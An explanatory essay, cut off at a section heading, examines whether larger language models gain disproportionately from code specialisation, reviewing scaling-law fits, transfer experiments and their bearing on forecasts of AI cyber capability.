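# Do larger, coding-specialised AI models gain disproportionately at software tasks, and what follows for cybersecurity forecasts?

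## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Developers can specialise a language model in software by training it on more code. People who follow the field often infer that this training helps larger models more. On that view, a large model with heavy coding training does better at software tasks than its size and its coding training would separately predict. The inference has no settled name or founding paper, and it usually comes up in passing to explain why a new model did better than expected. People often extend it to cybersecurity, because finding and exploiting flaws in programs depends largely on understanding code.

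In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong results on cybersecurity tests. This release prompted both the inference and its main rival. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, found it unsurprising that the model sat above trend on an index of general ability, because it is larger than the company's earlier models and so should gain from size on top of the gains that come with time. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, a self-described speculation, suggested instead that more scale brings broad but modest gains, and that a spike in one skill points to training aimed at that skill. Mowshowitz's argument needs only size and Beren's mainly needs targeted training, so the stronger idea that size and targeted training make each other more valuable goes beyond both arguments.

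This matters for forecasts of cyber capability. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. They first used a straight line to predict a model's general quality score from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from its general quality score. They fitted the curve to all the models they had because they expected the most advanced ones to follow the same relationship as the rest. If coding training adds more in larger models, the most advanced models will depart from that relationship and the forecast will be too low.

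The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tracks progress on cyber tasks to help governments prepare, found that two models released in spring 2026 substantially exceeded both of its earlier trend estimates. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put one of them, Mythos Preview, about seven months ahead of trend on an index of cyber benchmarks. How a government should respond depends on why a model exceeded the trend. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think-tank briefing, treats computing power as a source of cyber advantage and recommends keeping export controls. Beren suspects that the bottleneck is the training tasks and the software around them, which other developers can rebuild, and expects openly available models to reach similar levels within a year.

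### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function with N adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs the model over text or code split into D fragments, called tokens, and after each batch adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is roughly 6 × N × D, because for every token, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training procedure works out the correction.

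Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on a token is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, and 2.3 if it gave a probability of one tenth.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted one formula, a scaling law, to the losses:

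L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the penalty for finite model size, because a model with N parameters falls short of the perfect predictor even with ideal training. B/D^b is the penalty for finite training, because the model takes a limited number of steps on a sample of all possible text. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

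For general text, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. These values give a size penalty of about 0.35 for a model with one billion parameters, 0.16 for ten billion and 0.07 for a hundred billion. Each tenfold increase in parameters divides the penalty by about 2.2, so the gains shrink in absolute terms but never reach zero.

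A claim about larger models has to specify whether "larger" means more parameters or more training compute. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to check their results, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The two penalties in the formula add up to about 0.25 for Chinchilla and 0.30 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters.

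Released models add a further complication, because developers often train small models on far more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that minimise loss for a given training budget. They do this because small models cost less to run. A small model can therefore use a lot of compute in training. To account for this, Pimpale and colleagues converted each model's compute into the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under the formula.

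The formula also adds its terms together, so extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however many tokens there are. It therefore cannot represent a large model that learns more from each token than a small one does. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to code in *Scaling Laws for Code*, and also tried a newer one, the Farseer law, in which the effect of data depends on N. Fitting only the additive formula rules out in advance one way that size and training data could reinforce each other.

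### Where code enters the training

Developers can direct training towards code at several stages. The earliest is pre-training, in which the model learns from scratch to predict the next token and the developer chooses how much of the text is code. Luo and colleagues varied this share by training 117 models on pure code, 117 on 70% code and 30% natural language, and 117 on 30% code and 70% natural language.

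In continued pre-training, the developer trains an existing general model further on next-token prediction, now mostly on code. The model keeps much of its general knowledge, and the extra training usually takes far less compute than starting from scratch.

Post-training comes last. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning on code, it writes programs, automatic checks such as tests run on them, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in early 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described reinforcement learning as a second stage on top of an ordinary pre-trained model. Companies were then spending so little on this stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Such gains come from scaling up a new method from a low starting point. They could appear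 in a model of any size that was already reasonably capable, so they are little evidence of whether size and specialisation reinforce each other.

In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a task never earns a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Beren calls this the exploration barrier and regards supervised examples as the way to overcome it. A larger general model might overcome it more easily, which would be one way to gain disproportionately, although good examples could also help a small model overcome it.

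The harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and repeated attempts, can have effects that look like specialisation even though it involves no training. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a deliberately simple harness, while the best public harness known to use the same model reached 62.2%.

### Four claims in one

The common inference runs together four claims that can be true or false separately.

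The *size claim* is that general models improve faster at coding than at other skills as they get larger, without any specialisation. In terms of the scaling formula, the size penalty for code would fall faster than the penalty for prose, or would keep falling after the penalty for prose had flattened out. If the size claim is true, large models will look like coding specialists in test results even when their developers trained them on an ordinary mix of data.

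The *interaction claim* is that specialisation helps a larger model more, which is what "disproportionately" properly means here. This could be true because a larger model may extract more from the same code, and it solves more of the reinforcement-learning tasks at the outset. But a large general model has already learned much of what extra code would teach it, so specialisation may add less. Beren reports from experience with post-training that small models can fairly easily reach performance levels that previously took models with over a trillion parameters.

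According to the *multiplier claim*, specialisation acts like a fixed factor of extra compute at every model size, so it helps but does not interact with size. Amodei illustrates a "compute multiplier" with an example about efficiency improvements in general. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. An improvement worth a factor of two then gives 40% for $5 million and 60% for $50 million. If the results follow a straight line on a logarithmic cost scale, doubling the compute adds about six percentage points at every size, taking the $10 million model from 40% to 46% and the $100 million model from 60% to 66%.

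The large specialised model still comes first in this example. Its developer also saves more money in reaching the same score as before, $50 million compared with $5 million for the smaller model's developer. Neither fact is evidence of an interaction between size and specialisation, because the multiplier is two throughout.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the distinction with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. An improvement that shifts the whole line gives the same gain at every budget, while the gain from one that changes the slope can grow with the budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Under the multiplier claim f is constant, and under the interaction claim it rises with C.

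The multiplier could rise with model size. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, describes a hypothetical innovation that saves a factor of two for a model with 10^5 parameters and a factor of ten for one with 10^15. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates the compute saved by switching from an older rule for dividing compute between parameters and tokens to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. For each compute budget, it takes the lowest loss possible under the old rule and calculates how much compute the new rule needs to match it. The saving was 1.75-fold at the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. This improvement does not involve coding specialisation, so it leaves open how the multiplier for coding specialisation changes with model size.

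The last claim is the *transfer claim*, that gains in coding carry over to cybersecurity. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) make it in the scenario *AI 2027*, where the training environments that teach an imagined model to code and browse the web on its own "also make it a good hacker". Beren makes a weaker claim, that software skills gave Mythos Preview the start it needed, and guesses that the large improvement came from training on cyber tasks themselves. Epoch AI also separates vulnerability discovery (finding a weakness in software) from exploit development (building something that uses a known weakness). Coding gains could carry over to one and barely affect the other.

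### A comparison of four models

The smallest experiment that can test the interaction claim compares the scores of four models on the same coding test: a small general model, a small specialised model, a large general model and a large specialised model.

| | General | Specialised in code |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | W | X |
| Large model | Y | Z |

Specialisation improves the small model by X − W and the large model by Z − Y. The interaction is the difference between these gains, (Z − Y) − (X − W). A positive result supports the interaction claim, and a negative one means that specialisation helps small models more. The calculation needs all four models. Comparing Z with Y shows only that specialisation helps, and comparing Z with X shows only that size helps. If a large coding model beats a small general one (Z against W), the difference combines both effects in unknown proportions.

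The models should come from one family, have the same general pre-training data, and be tested with the same harness and number of attempts. It is harder to decide what counts as the same specialisation. Suppose the small model has one billion parameters, the large one has ten billion, and both are trained on 100 billion tokens of code. By the 6 × N × D rule, the large model then receives ten times as much specialisation compute. If the experimenter equalises compute instead, the large model gets only a tenth as much code as the small one. If the code grows in proportion to the parameters, the large model gets ten times the small model's tokens and a hundred times its compute. All three experiments are sensible, but they may give different results.

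Noise makes a small interaction hard to detect. On a test with 500 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The interaction combines four such scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is twice as large, about 4.5 points. An apparent interaction of five points would therefore be little evidence of a real one. Giving all four models the same tasks cancels some of the noise. Testing more model sizes also helps, and it shows whether the gain rises steadily with size or appears between only one pair of sizes by chance.

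### Why the scale of measurement matters

Even a noiseless experiment can lead to contradictory conclusions, depending on how the experimenter measures gains. This is easy to see with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate). Log-odds are zero at a success rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above.

Suppose specialisation adds one unit of log-odds at every model size, and three general models, from smallest to largest, start at log-odds of −3, −1 and 2.

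| Model | General | Specialised | Gain in percentage points | Success rate multiplied by | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Larger | 26.9% | 50.0% | 23.1 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Still larger | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 1.1 | 60% |

Although specialisation has the same underlying effect at all three sizes by construction, the middle model gains three times as many percentage points as the small one. Comparing only those two models would therefore suggest a strong positive interaction between size and specialisation. Comparing the two larger models would suggest a negative one, and comparing the smallest with the largest would show none. Ratios of success rates make specialisation look most effective in the small model, while the share of failures removed makes it look most effective in the largest.

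*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains why converting every score into log-odds does not settle how much better one model is than another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, uses the same S-shaped curve as the example, so on a typical benchmark a move from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a move from 27% to 88% as three. Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well, and the distances between scores depend on which curve is chosen. In Lewis's view, benchmarks can show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Loss does not solve this problem either. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which is measured in real units and is somewhat related to intelligence, but a person who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

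Some findings don't depend on the units used for scores. If specialisation lowers the small model's score and raises the large model's, the two effects will still have opposite signs after any order-preserving conversion. The compute multiplier is also fairly robust, because it only requires finding the general model that scores the same as the specialised one, and equal scores stay equal when converted. Suppose general models in the example gain two units of log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute. A one-unit gain is then equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.2, so the multiplier is constant across model sizes whether scores are given as percentages or log-odds.

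Finding those matches requires general models at many closely spaced sizes, which is expensive. Near the top of a benchmark, where scores bunch together, a small error in the score becomes a large error in the multiplier. If a specialised model beats every existing general model, it has no match, and the experimenter has to extrapolate the general models' curve beyond its last point.

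## Scaling-law fits: does coding improve faster with model size?

The size claim is the easiest of the four to test on small models, because a scaling law describes how fast loss falls as parameters increase. Three research groups have trained enough models from scratch to fit such laws for code. Luo and colleagues trained models on code alone. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, 2025) compared code with factual knowledge in the same general-purpose models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, 2025) fitted a separate law to each of seven programming languages.

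All three groups call for more training data for code. Luo and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that extra parameters help code more than they help prose. This is compatible with the call for more data.

### A formula for code

Most released coding models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so Luo and colleagues expected code to stop benefiting from size sooner than prose does. To check, they trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters only on public code, using 2 to 128 billion tokens. They measured loss on 6.3 million tokens from a company's internal codebase, which engineers had written for real products. That code was unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen it. The study appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

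Their fit of the additive formula is:

L = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

Luo and colleagues give no unit for the loss. Values this low are more plausible as a loss per character than per token, so they cannot safely be compared directly with Hoffmann and colleagues' values for general text.

The exponents are easier to compare because they don't depend on the unit. For code, multiplying the parameters by ten divides the size penalty by about 3.1, and multiplying the tokens by ten divides the data penalty by about 2.0. For general text, the figures are 2.2 and 1.9. The size penalty therefore shrinks faster for code, which also leaves less of it for further growth to remove.

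The table gives the formula's results for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and for three ways of using about ten times as much compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.0229 | 0.0398 | 0.282 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.0075 | 0.0398 | 0.267 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.0229 | 0.0200 | 0.262 |
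| 2.2 billion | 450 billion | 0.0156 | 0.0254 | 0.260 |

Ten times the data lowers the loss more than ten times the parameters does. The extra data removes only half of the data penalty, while the extra parameters remove two thirds of the size penalty, but the data penalty was larger. Increasing both lowers the loss slightly more than increasing either alone. These losses are extrapolations, because all three scaled-up models lie outside the range of the 117 runs in parameters, tokens or both.

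### The Farseer law

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models, mostly on English web text, to test whether model size and data affect loss separately, as the additive formula assumes. For each model size, they measured how much the loss fell each time they multiplied the number of tokens by about 1.4. The drop depended on model size.

Their replacement, the Farseer law, gives every model size its own data curve:

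L = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

U(N) is the loss that a model with N parameters would reach with unlimited data. B(N) sets how large its data penalty is, and A(N) sets how fast that penalty shrinks as data increases. All three change smoothly with N. Li and colleagues fitted the law to models with up to 6.4 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of a 25.1-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.47%. Across all their test points outside the fitted range, the average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the additive formula.

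Luo and colleagues found little difference between the two forms on their 117 code models, with average errors of 0.82% for the Farseer law and 1.03% for the additive formula. They then trained three more models at a larger budget, reported as 5.36 × 10^21 operations, and divided that budget differently each time.

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Measured loss | Farseer prediction | Additive prediction |
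|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2593 | 0.2657 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2535 | 0.2623 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2558 | 0.2629 |

The Farseer law's predictions were closer in all three cases. The middle model also beat one with nearly three times as many parameters trained on the same budget. The usual 20 tokens per parameter gave a loss 1.2% higher than 150. Three runs can't locate the best ratio exactly, but they suggest it lies well above 20 and below 424.

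### Why a steep size curve calls for more data

It may seem odd that the size penalty for code falls so steeply and that the best coding model for a given budget is nevertheless a fairly small one. The algebra of the additive formula explains why. A developer with a fixed budget should keep shifting compute between parameters and tokens until one per cent more of either would lower the loss equally. This happens when

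a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Combined with C = 6 × N × D, this condition implies that the best number of parameters rises in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)), and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). A larger size exponent a therefore shifts the best split towards data, because the size penalty shrinks so quickly that a modest increase in parameters makes it small. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the data penalty.

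The exponents for code imply that a tenfold increase in the compute budget should go towards about 2.4 times the parameters and 4.2 times the tokens. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues found for general text imply about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. The fit for code therefore implies both a steep size curve and a greater need for data.

The best model size keeps rising with the compute budget, so a need for more data is also no argument against large coding models. Luo and colleagues think released coding models are small because good code is scarce and tasks such as code completion need fast answers. Their own training set held 895.5 billion tokens. At 150 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 6 billion parameters, while a model with 100 billion would need 15 trillion tokens of code. In their fit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises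 with the budget, so the larger model would actually need more than that.

### Code compared with factual knowledge

Luo and colleagues trained models only on code, but the claim that coding improves faster with model size is about general models. Roberts and colleagues came closer to testing that claim because they measured two skills in the same models. About 58% of the text used to train those models was rich in facts, and 20% was code.

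Roberts and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. The models ranged from 40 million to 8 billion parameters. Within a budget, larger models received fewer tokens. At the smallest budget, a model with 100 million parameters can train on about 10 billion tokens, but one with 1 billion parameters can train on only about 1 billion. Plotting loss against size for a single budget gives a U-shaped equal-compute curve, because the smallest models cannot make full use of their data and the largest are trained on too little. The lowest point marks the best size for that budget.

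They then drew curves for 19 datasets that test either coding or factual knowledge, using the model's loss on the correct answer as the score. They call a skill data-hungry if its best model size is smaller than the one Meta's Llama 3 team had estimated from loss on general text, and capacity-hungry if it is larger. On average, code was data-hungry and factual knowledge was capacity-hungry. Roberts and colleagues formed this hypothesis on one set of datasets and confirmed it on a held-back set. The balance of the training text explains only part of the difference. In a check at the smallest budget, the best model size was still larger for knowledge than for code when each had the same share of the text.

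Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress than code. A model can't work out most facts from a rule, so it has to store them one by one, which takes parameters. Luo and colleagues similarly suggest that code repeats a limited set of rules and patterns, so a model needs a huge number of tokens before it encounters much that is new. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

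If "larger" means more parameters for the same compute, these results are evidence against the claim that larger models gain disproportionately at coding, because using more parameters and fewer training tokens suits factual recall better than coding. They are weaker evidence about models that are larger because they used more compute. The best model size for both skills rises with compute, but it doesn't show which skill improves faster as compute increases.

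### Seven programming languages

Yang and colleagues question whether code has a single scaling law. They trained separate models on Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. For each language, they used ten model sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens, for a total of 420 runs.

Python had the highest exponents for both model size and data, so its penalties shrank fastest with scale. Rust's exponents were notably smaller. A test made mostly of Python will therefore make coding look more responsive to model size than one made mostly of Rust. Yang and colleagues think Rust's strict syntax and explicit type labels let small models learn it from relatively little data, while Python leaves programmers more freedom. Python also had the highest estimated loss for a perfect predictor, and C# the lowest. The seven languages do not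 include C or C++, which programmers have used for much security-critical software.

Yang and colleagues found that loss fell more steeply with more data than with larger models in all seven languages, though this doesn't settle how to divide a budget between the two. Their combined formula for several languages, fitted to losses on writing and translating code, has an exponent of 0.22 for size and 0.69 for data. The fit by Luo and colleagues has the larger exponent for size, at 0.49 compared with 0.30 for data.

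The combined formula implies that, for the best split, parameters should grow as C^0.76 and tokens only as C^0.24. The data penalty shrinks so quickly as tokens are added that a developer with a growing budget should spend most of the increase on parameters. Yang and colleagues conclude instead that languages with a high data exponent relative to their size exponent favour larger datasets. That can be true at a particular budget, depending on the constants A and B, but under the additive formula it stops being true as budgets grow.

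The three papers call for more data in different senses. Luo and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues both found that, for a given amount of compute, code does best with a smaller model and more tokens than is usually recommended. Yang and colleagues found that performance improves more steeply with data than with model size. None of the three found that performance on code stops improving as models get larger.

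### Is the size curve steeper for code than for prose?

Luo and colleagues compared code with prose by plotting a fitted Farseer surface for each. The prose surface visibly flattens at large scales while the code surface stays steep, so they concluded that extra parameters bring larger gains in code.

The surfaces differ in their training and test data as well as their subject. The published Farseer law for prose comes from models that Li and colleagues trained mostly on web text, with less than 5% code, and tested on web pages, textbooks and academic papers. The code surface comes from models trained only on code and tested on one company's codebase. A codebase with more boilerplate, or papers with more unusual terms, could change the shape of either surface. Roberts and colleagues found that, with their standard training mix, switching between three validation sets moved the estimated best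 model size by over 30% at the smallest budget and by over 10% at the three largest.

Even if the two laws are comparable, they don't support the conclusion at the scales where both groups trained models. The table shows how much the loss falls under each published formula.

| Change | Fall in code loss | Fall in prose loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 3 billion parameters, with 10 billion tokens | 8% | 11% |
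| 0.3 to 3 billion parameters, with 100 billion tokens | 11% | 14% |
| 10 to 100 billion tokens, with 0.3 billion parameters | 11% | 7% |
| 10 to 100 billion tokens, with 3 billion parameters | 15% | 10% |
| 10 to 100 billion parameters, with 10 trillion tokens | 15% | 13% |

In the first four rows, extra parameters help prose more than code, while extra data helps code more, which agrees with Roberts and colleagues. Extra parameters help code more than prose only in the last row, at a scale far beyond any model either group trained.

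These percentages are based on the total loss, which includes an unavoidable part, so the same improvement looks smaller as a percentage when the test text is less predictable. A fair test would train one family of models on one mix of text, measure the loss on code and prose at every size, and estimate the unavoidable part of each.

The third and fourth rows also bear on the interaction claim. The same tenfold increase in code lowers the loss by 11% in the smaller model and 15% in the larger one, and the absolute reduction is also bigger in the larger model. But the same pattern appears with prose, which suggests that larger models make better use of extra data of any kind. The comparison also doesn't include a general model that was later specialised, so it can't show whether specialisation helps larger models more.

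### Beyond the fitted range

The largest budget in these three sets of scaling fits is 5.36 × 10^21 operations, used in Luo and colleagues' final check. Li and colleagues say that training a leading model often takes more than 10^25 operations, which is about 2,000 times as many. When the fits are extrapolated that far, the result depends more on the choice of formula than on the data it was fitted to.

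Luo and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same 117 runs, and their predictions for large models differ considerably. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the additive formula predicts a loss of 0.232 and the Farseer law predicts 0.173. According to the additive formula, going from 10 to 100 billion parameters with the same data lowers the loss by only 2%, which would mean that size has almost stopped mattering for code. The Farseer law puts the reduction at 15%, which would mean that size matters as much as it did in the small models.

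The gap arises because the additive formula has a floor of 0.2193, while the fitted Farseer law has one close to zero. Luo and colleagues defend the lower floor by arguing that a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a training set, so only one token ever follows it there, and a powerful enough model could in principle predict that token with certainty. However, this argument applies to text the model has already seen. When a programmer writes something new, even an ideal predictor would sometimes be wrong, so a floor near zero is doubtful for unseen code. The Farseer law may still predict better over the next few increases in scale.

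Li and colleagues compared a training mix that was 85% English with one that was half English and half Chinese. Their fitted surfaces show that the mix that does better in small runs can do worse in larger ones. A comparison between code and prose could also reverse as runs get larger, which is another reason for caution.

### From loss to finished tasks

Software users care whether a program works, but loss measures this only indirectly. A model can predict most of a program correctly and still make one mistake that breaks it.

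*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reported that, across many models, benchmark scores rose linearly as loss fell. It measured loss in bits per character, which allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. On individual coding benchmarks, the correlation between score and loss was between −0.9 and −1.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that this line did not hold for newer coding models. The researchers tested open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. Some models lose marks only because they format their answers badly, so the researchers first trained each model briefly on 4,995 examples of the expected format, stopping when fewer than 1% of its answers were empty.

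Scores then followed a curve. When Xuyang and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's overall score against its bits per character, the points lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.956. They report a typical error of 5.7% for this fit and 11.5% for a straight line through the original scores. The two errors are hard to compare because one fit predicts logarithms and the other predicts scores. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier study covered only a short stretch of the curve, so the relationship looked straight.

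If the logarithm of the score rises linearly as loss falls, each equal drop in loss multiplies the score by the same factor. For example, a drop that multiplies scores by 1.3 raises a 20% score to 26% and a 60% score to 78%, so the better model gains three times as many points. Better models are often larger, so scores can again suggest an interaction that is absent from the loss. This relationship must eventually break down, because no score can exceed 100%.

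The link between loss and score is also too loose for precise forecasts. The fit was worse for each type of task alone than for all of them together. The spread was especially wide for program repair, and the fit was poor for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues say that loss can't yet predict a model's score accurately.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by training models of several sizes on the same trillion tokens, nine tenths of them code, and measuring how often the models' programs passed on the first attempt. The average success rate over five programming languages was 9.8% with 0.5 billion parameters, 17.0% with 1.5 billion, 21.6% with 3 billion and 32.5% with 7 billion. The last step brought the largest gain in percentage points, although it little more than doubled the parameters while the first step tripled them. In log-odds the gains were much more even,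 at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for each doubling. Larger models were clearly better at writing working programs, but Yang and colleagues report no matching series for other tasks, so we can't tell from these results whether size helps coding more.

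## Training experiments: is specialisation worth more in a larger model?

To test whether specialising in code is worth more in a larger model, researchers have to vary both the size of the model and the amount of code it is trained on. Some have trained general models further on code or another subject, and others have changed the share of code from the start of training. None of these experiments clearly shows a greater benefit in larger models. A few point that way, but a shortage of training data could explain the result in most of those.

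### What general text teaches a model about Python

In the earliest of these experiments, reported in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained some models only on Python and others first on ordinary text and then on Python. The largest models and datasets were about 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

They expressed the benefit of the text as an amount of Python. Suppose a model has read text and then D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size that starts from scratch needs more Python than that to reach the same loss. The extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, one formula fitted the results well:

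D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

The table gives the formula's results for two model sizes and two amounts of Python.

| Parameters | D_T with 1 million characters of Python | D_T with 10 million characters of Python |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 104 million | 158 million |
| 100 million | 250 million | 379 million |

Using a model with ten times the parameters multiplies the effective data by 2.4, while using ten times as much Python data multiplies it by 1.5. A tenfold larger model therefore increases the effective data about as much as a hundredfold larger Python dataset.

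D_T measures what general training contributes to coding, and in the formula this contribution grows with model size. Specialised training enters through D_F, and its effect is the same factor of 1.5 in both rows, so the result doesn't prove that specialisation pays off more in larger models. Measured in characters, the extra Python adds 54 million to the smaller model's effective data and 129 million to the larger one's, which looks like an interaction. On a log scale, the effects of model size and specialisation add up, so there is no interaction.

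Hernandez and colleagues also ran a closer test of the interaction claim. They pre-trained a third set of models on half text and half code in languages other than Python, then trained them on Python as before. For these models the constant rose from 19,000 to 210,000 and the exponent on D_F fell to 0.096, but the exponent on N stayed at 0.38. Including code in the pre-training mix therefore multiplies the effective data by the same factor at every model size, about 3.5 with one million characters of Python. This fixed multiplier applies to data rather than compute.

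If effective data is multiplied by a fixed factor, the change in loss depends on the scaling law. Under the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the larger model's loss falls slightly less, because it already has more effective data and so limited data adds less to its loss. Hernandez and colleagues instead put effective data into an older scaling law, under which the loss falls by the same percentage at every model size when data is the main limit.

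### When earlier training gets in the way

The transfer formula stops working when Python is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only to cases in which the model had at most a tenth of the Python needed to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Their whole Python dataset held 22 billion characters. Luo and colleagues had far more code, so current coding models may well fall outside the formula's range.

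On Python datasets of more than 100 million characters, models with one million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch than when first pre-trained on text. Small pre-trained models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the Python needed to get within 1% of the best possible loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the earlier training seems to fix the parameters in a state that makes it hard for the model to adapt.

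If only small models ossify, heavy training on code would bring a large general model closer to its full potential than a small one, which would be a real interaction between size and specialisation. The evidence for this is weak. Hernandez and colleagues saw ossification in small models and say that large ones may behave differently, but they did not test this. They also used training settings chosen for text, and suspect that better settings might have solved the problem. Ossification is also a disadvantage relative to training from scratch, so a small general model can still gain a lot from training on Python, even if it ends up behind a model trained only on Python.

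### How much is left to learn

A general model that has already read a great deal may have less left to learn from specialised data. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, described this with a formula borrowed from research on images:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here p is the number of pre-training steps, f is the amount of specialised data and E is again the unavoidable loss. The transfer gap, G, is the part of the loss that only specialised data can reduce, however long general training lasts.

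One of Barnett's datasets contained biographies from a fictional universe. For this dataset, the fitted value of the bracket is 4.41 after 1,000 pre-training steps and 2.62 after 143,000. Increasing the specialised data from 10 units to 100 lowers the loss by 0.82 for the model pre-trained for 1,000 steps and by 0.49 for the one pre-trained for 143,000. The absolute gain is smaller for the better-trained model because it had less to learn, but the avoidable part of the loss falls by about a quarter in both cases.

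The formula guarantees a constant proportional gain, so the fit cannot independently show that the gain is constant. Barnett also tested several other formulas on results outside the fitted range, and none predicted them much better. The experiments used one 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at 15 points during pre-training, and very small specialised datasets, none of which was code. They therefore test the effect of longer pre-training but not of model size. Barnett speculates that the transfer gap shrinks as models grow. If so, specialised data would bring larger models a smaller absolute gain.

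Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, did vary the size, and code was one of their six subjects. They took general models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters and continued their pre-training on nine different mixes, from purely general text to purely specialised text. Their formula for the loss on the specialised subject is:

L = E + A/N^a + B × r^h/D^b + C/(r + ε)^g

The share of specialised text is r, and ε is a small constant that keeps the last term finite when r is zero. Because of the third term, additional training lowers the loss more when the share of specialised text is higher. The number of parameters appears only in the second term, so raising the share of code from 20% to 80% lowers the loss by the same amount in every model. As a percentage, that reduction is bigger in a larger model, because its loss was lower to begin with.

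Que and colleagues compared five formulas, all of which put model size in a separate term, so the comparison didn't test whether the gain from code changes with size. They did fit the chosen formula to two of the three model sizes and use it to predict results at the third. Across the six subjects, it explained about 95% of the variation in specialised loss at the size left out. If the gain depended strongly on size, those predictions would probably have been less accurate. A weaker dependence could have gone unnoticed, because much of the variation came from the data mix and the amount of training.

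A more recent fit suggests that continued pre-training can quickly reach diminishing returns. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) reports shallow loss curves for models that continued training on financial filings. It suggests that the models had already learned the language well, so the extra text mostly refined their terminology and phrasing. Its figures for larger models are projections, so they cannot show whether larger models gain more or less.

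### Law, medicine and accounting

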